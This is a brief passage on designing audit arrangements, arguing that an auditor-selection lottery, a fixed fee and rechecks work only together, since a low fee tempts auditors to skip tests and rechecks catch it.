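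A sponsor who has to bargain over these sentences should keep the lottery, the fixed fee and the rechecks together. If the fee were too low, auditors would have reason to skip tests even with a lottery, and without rechecks nobody would notice.
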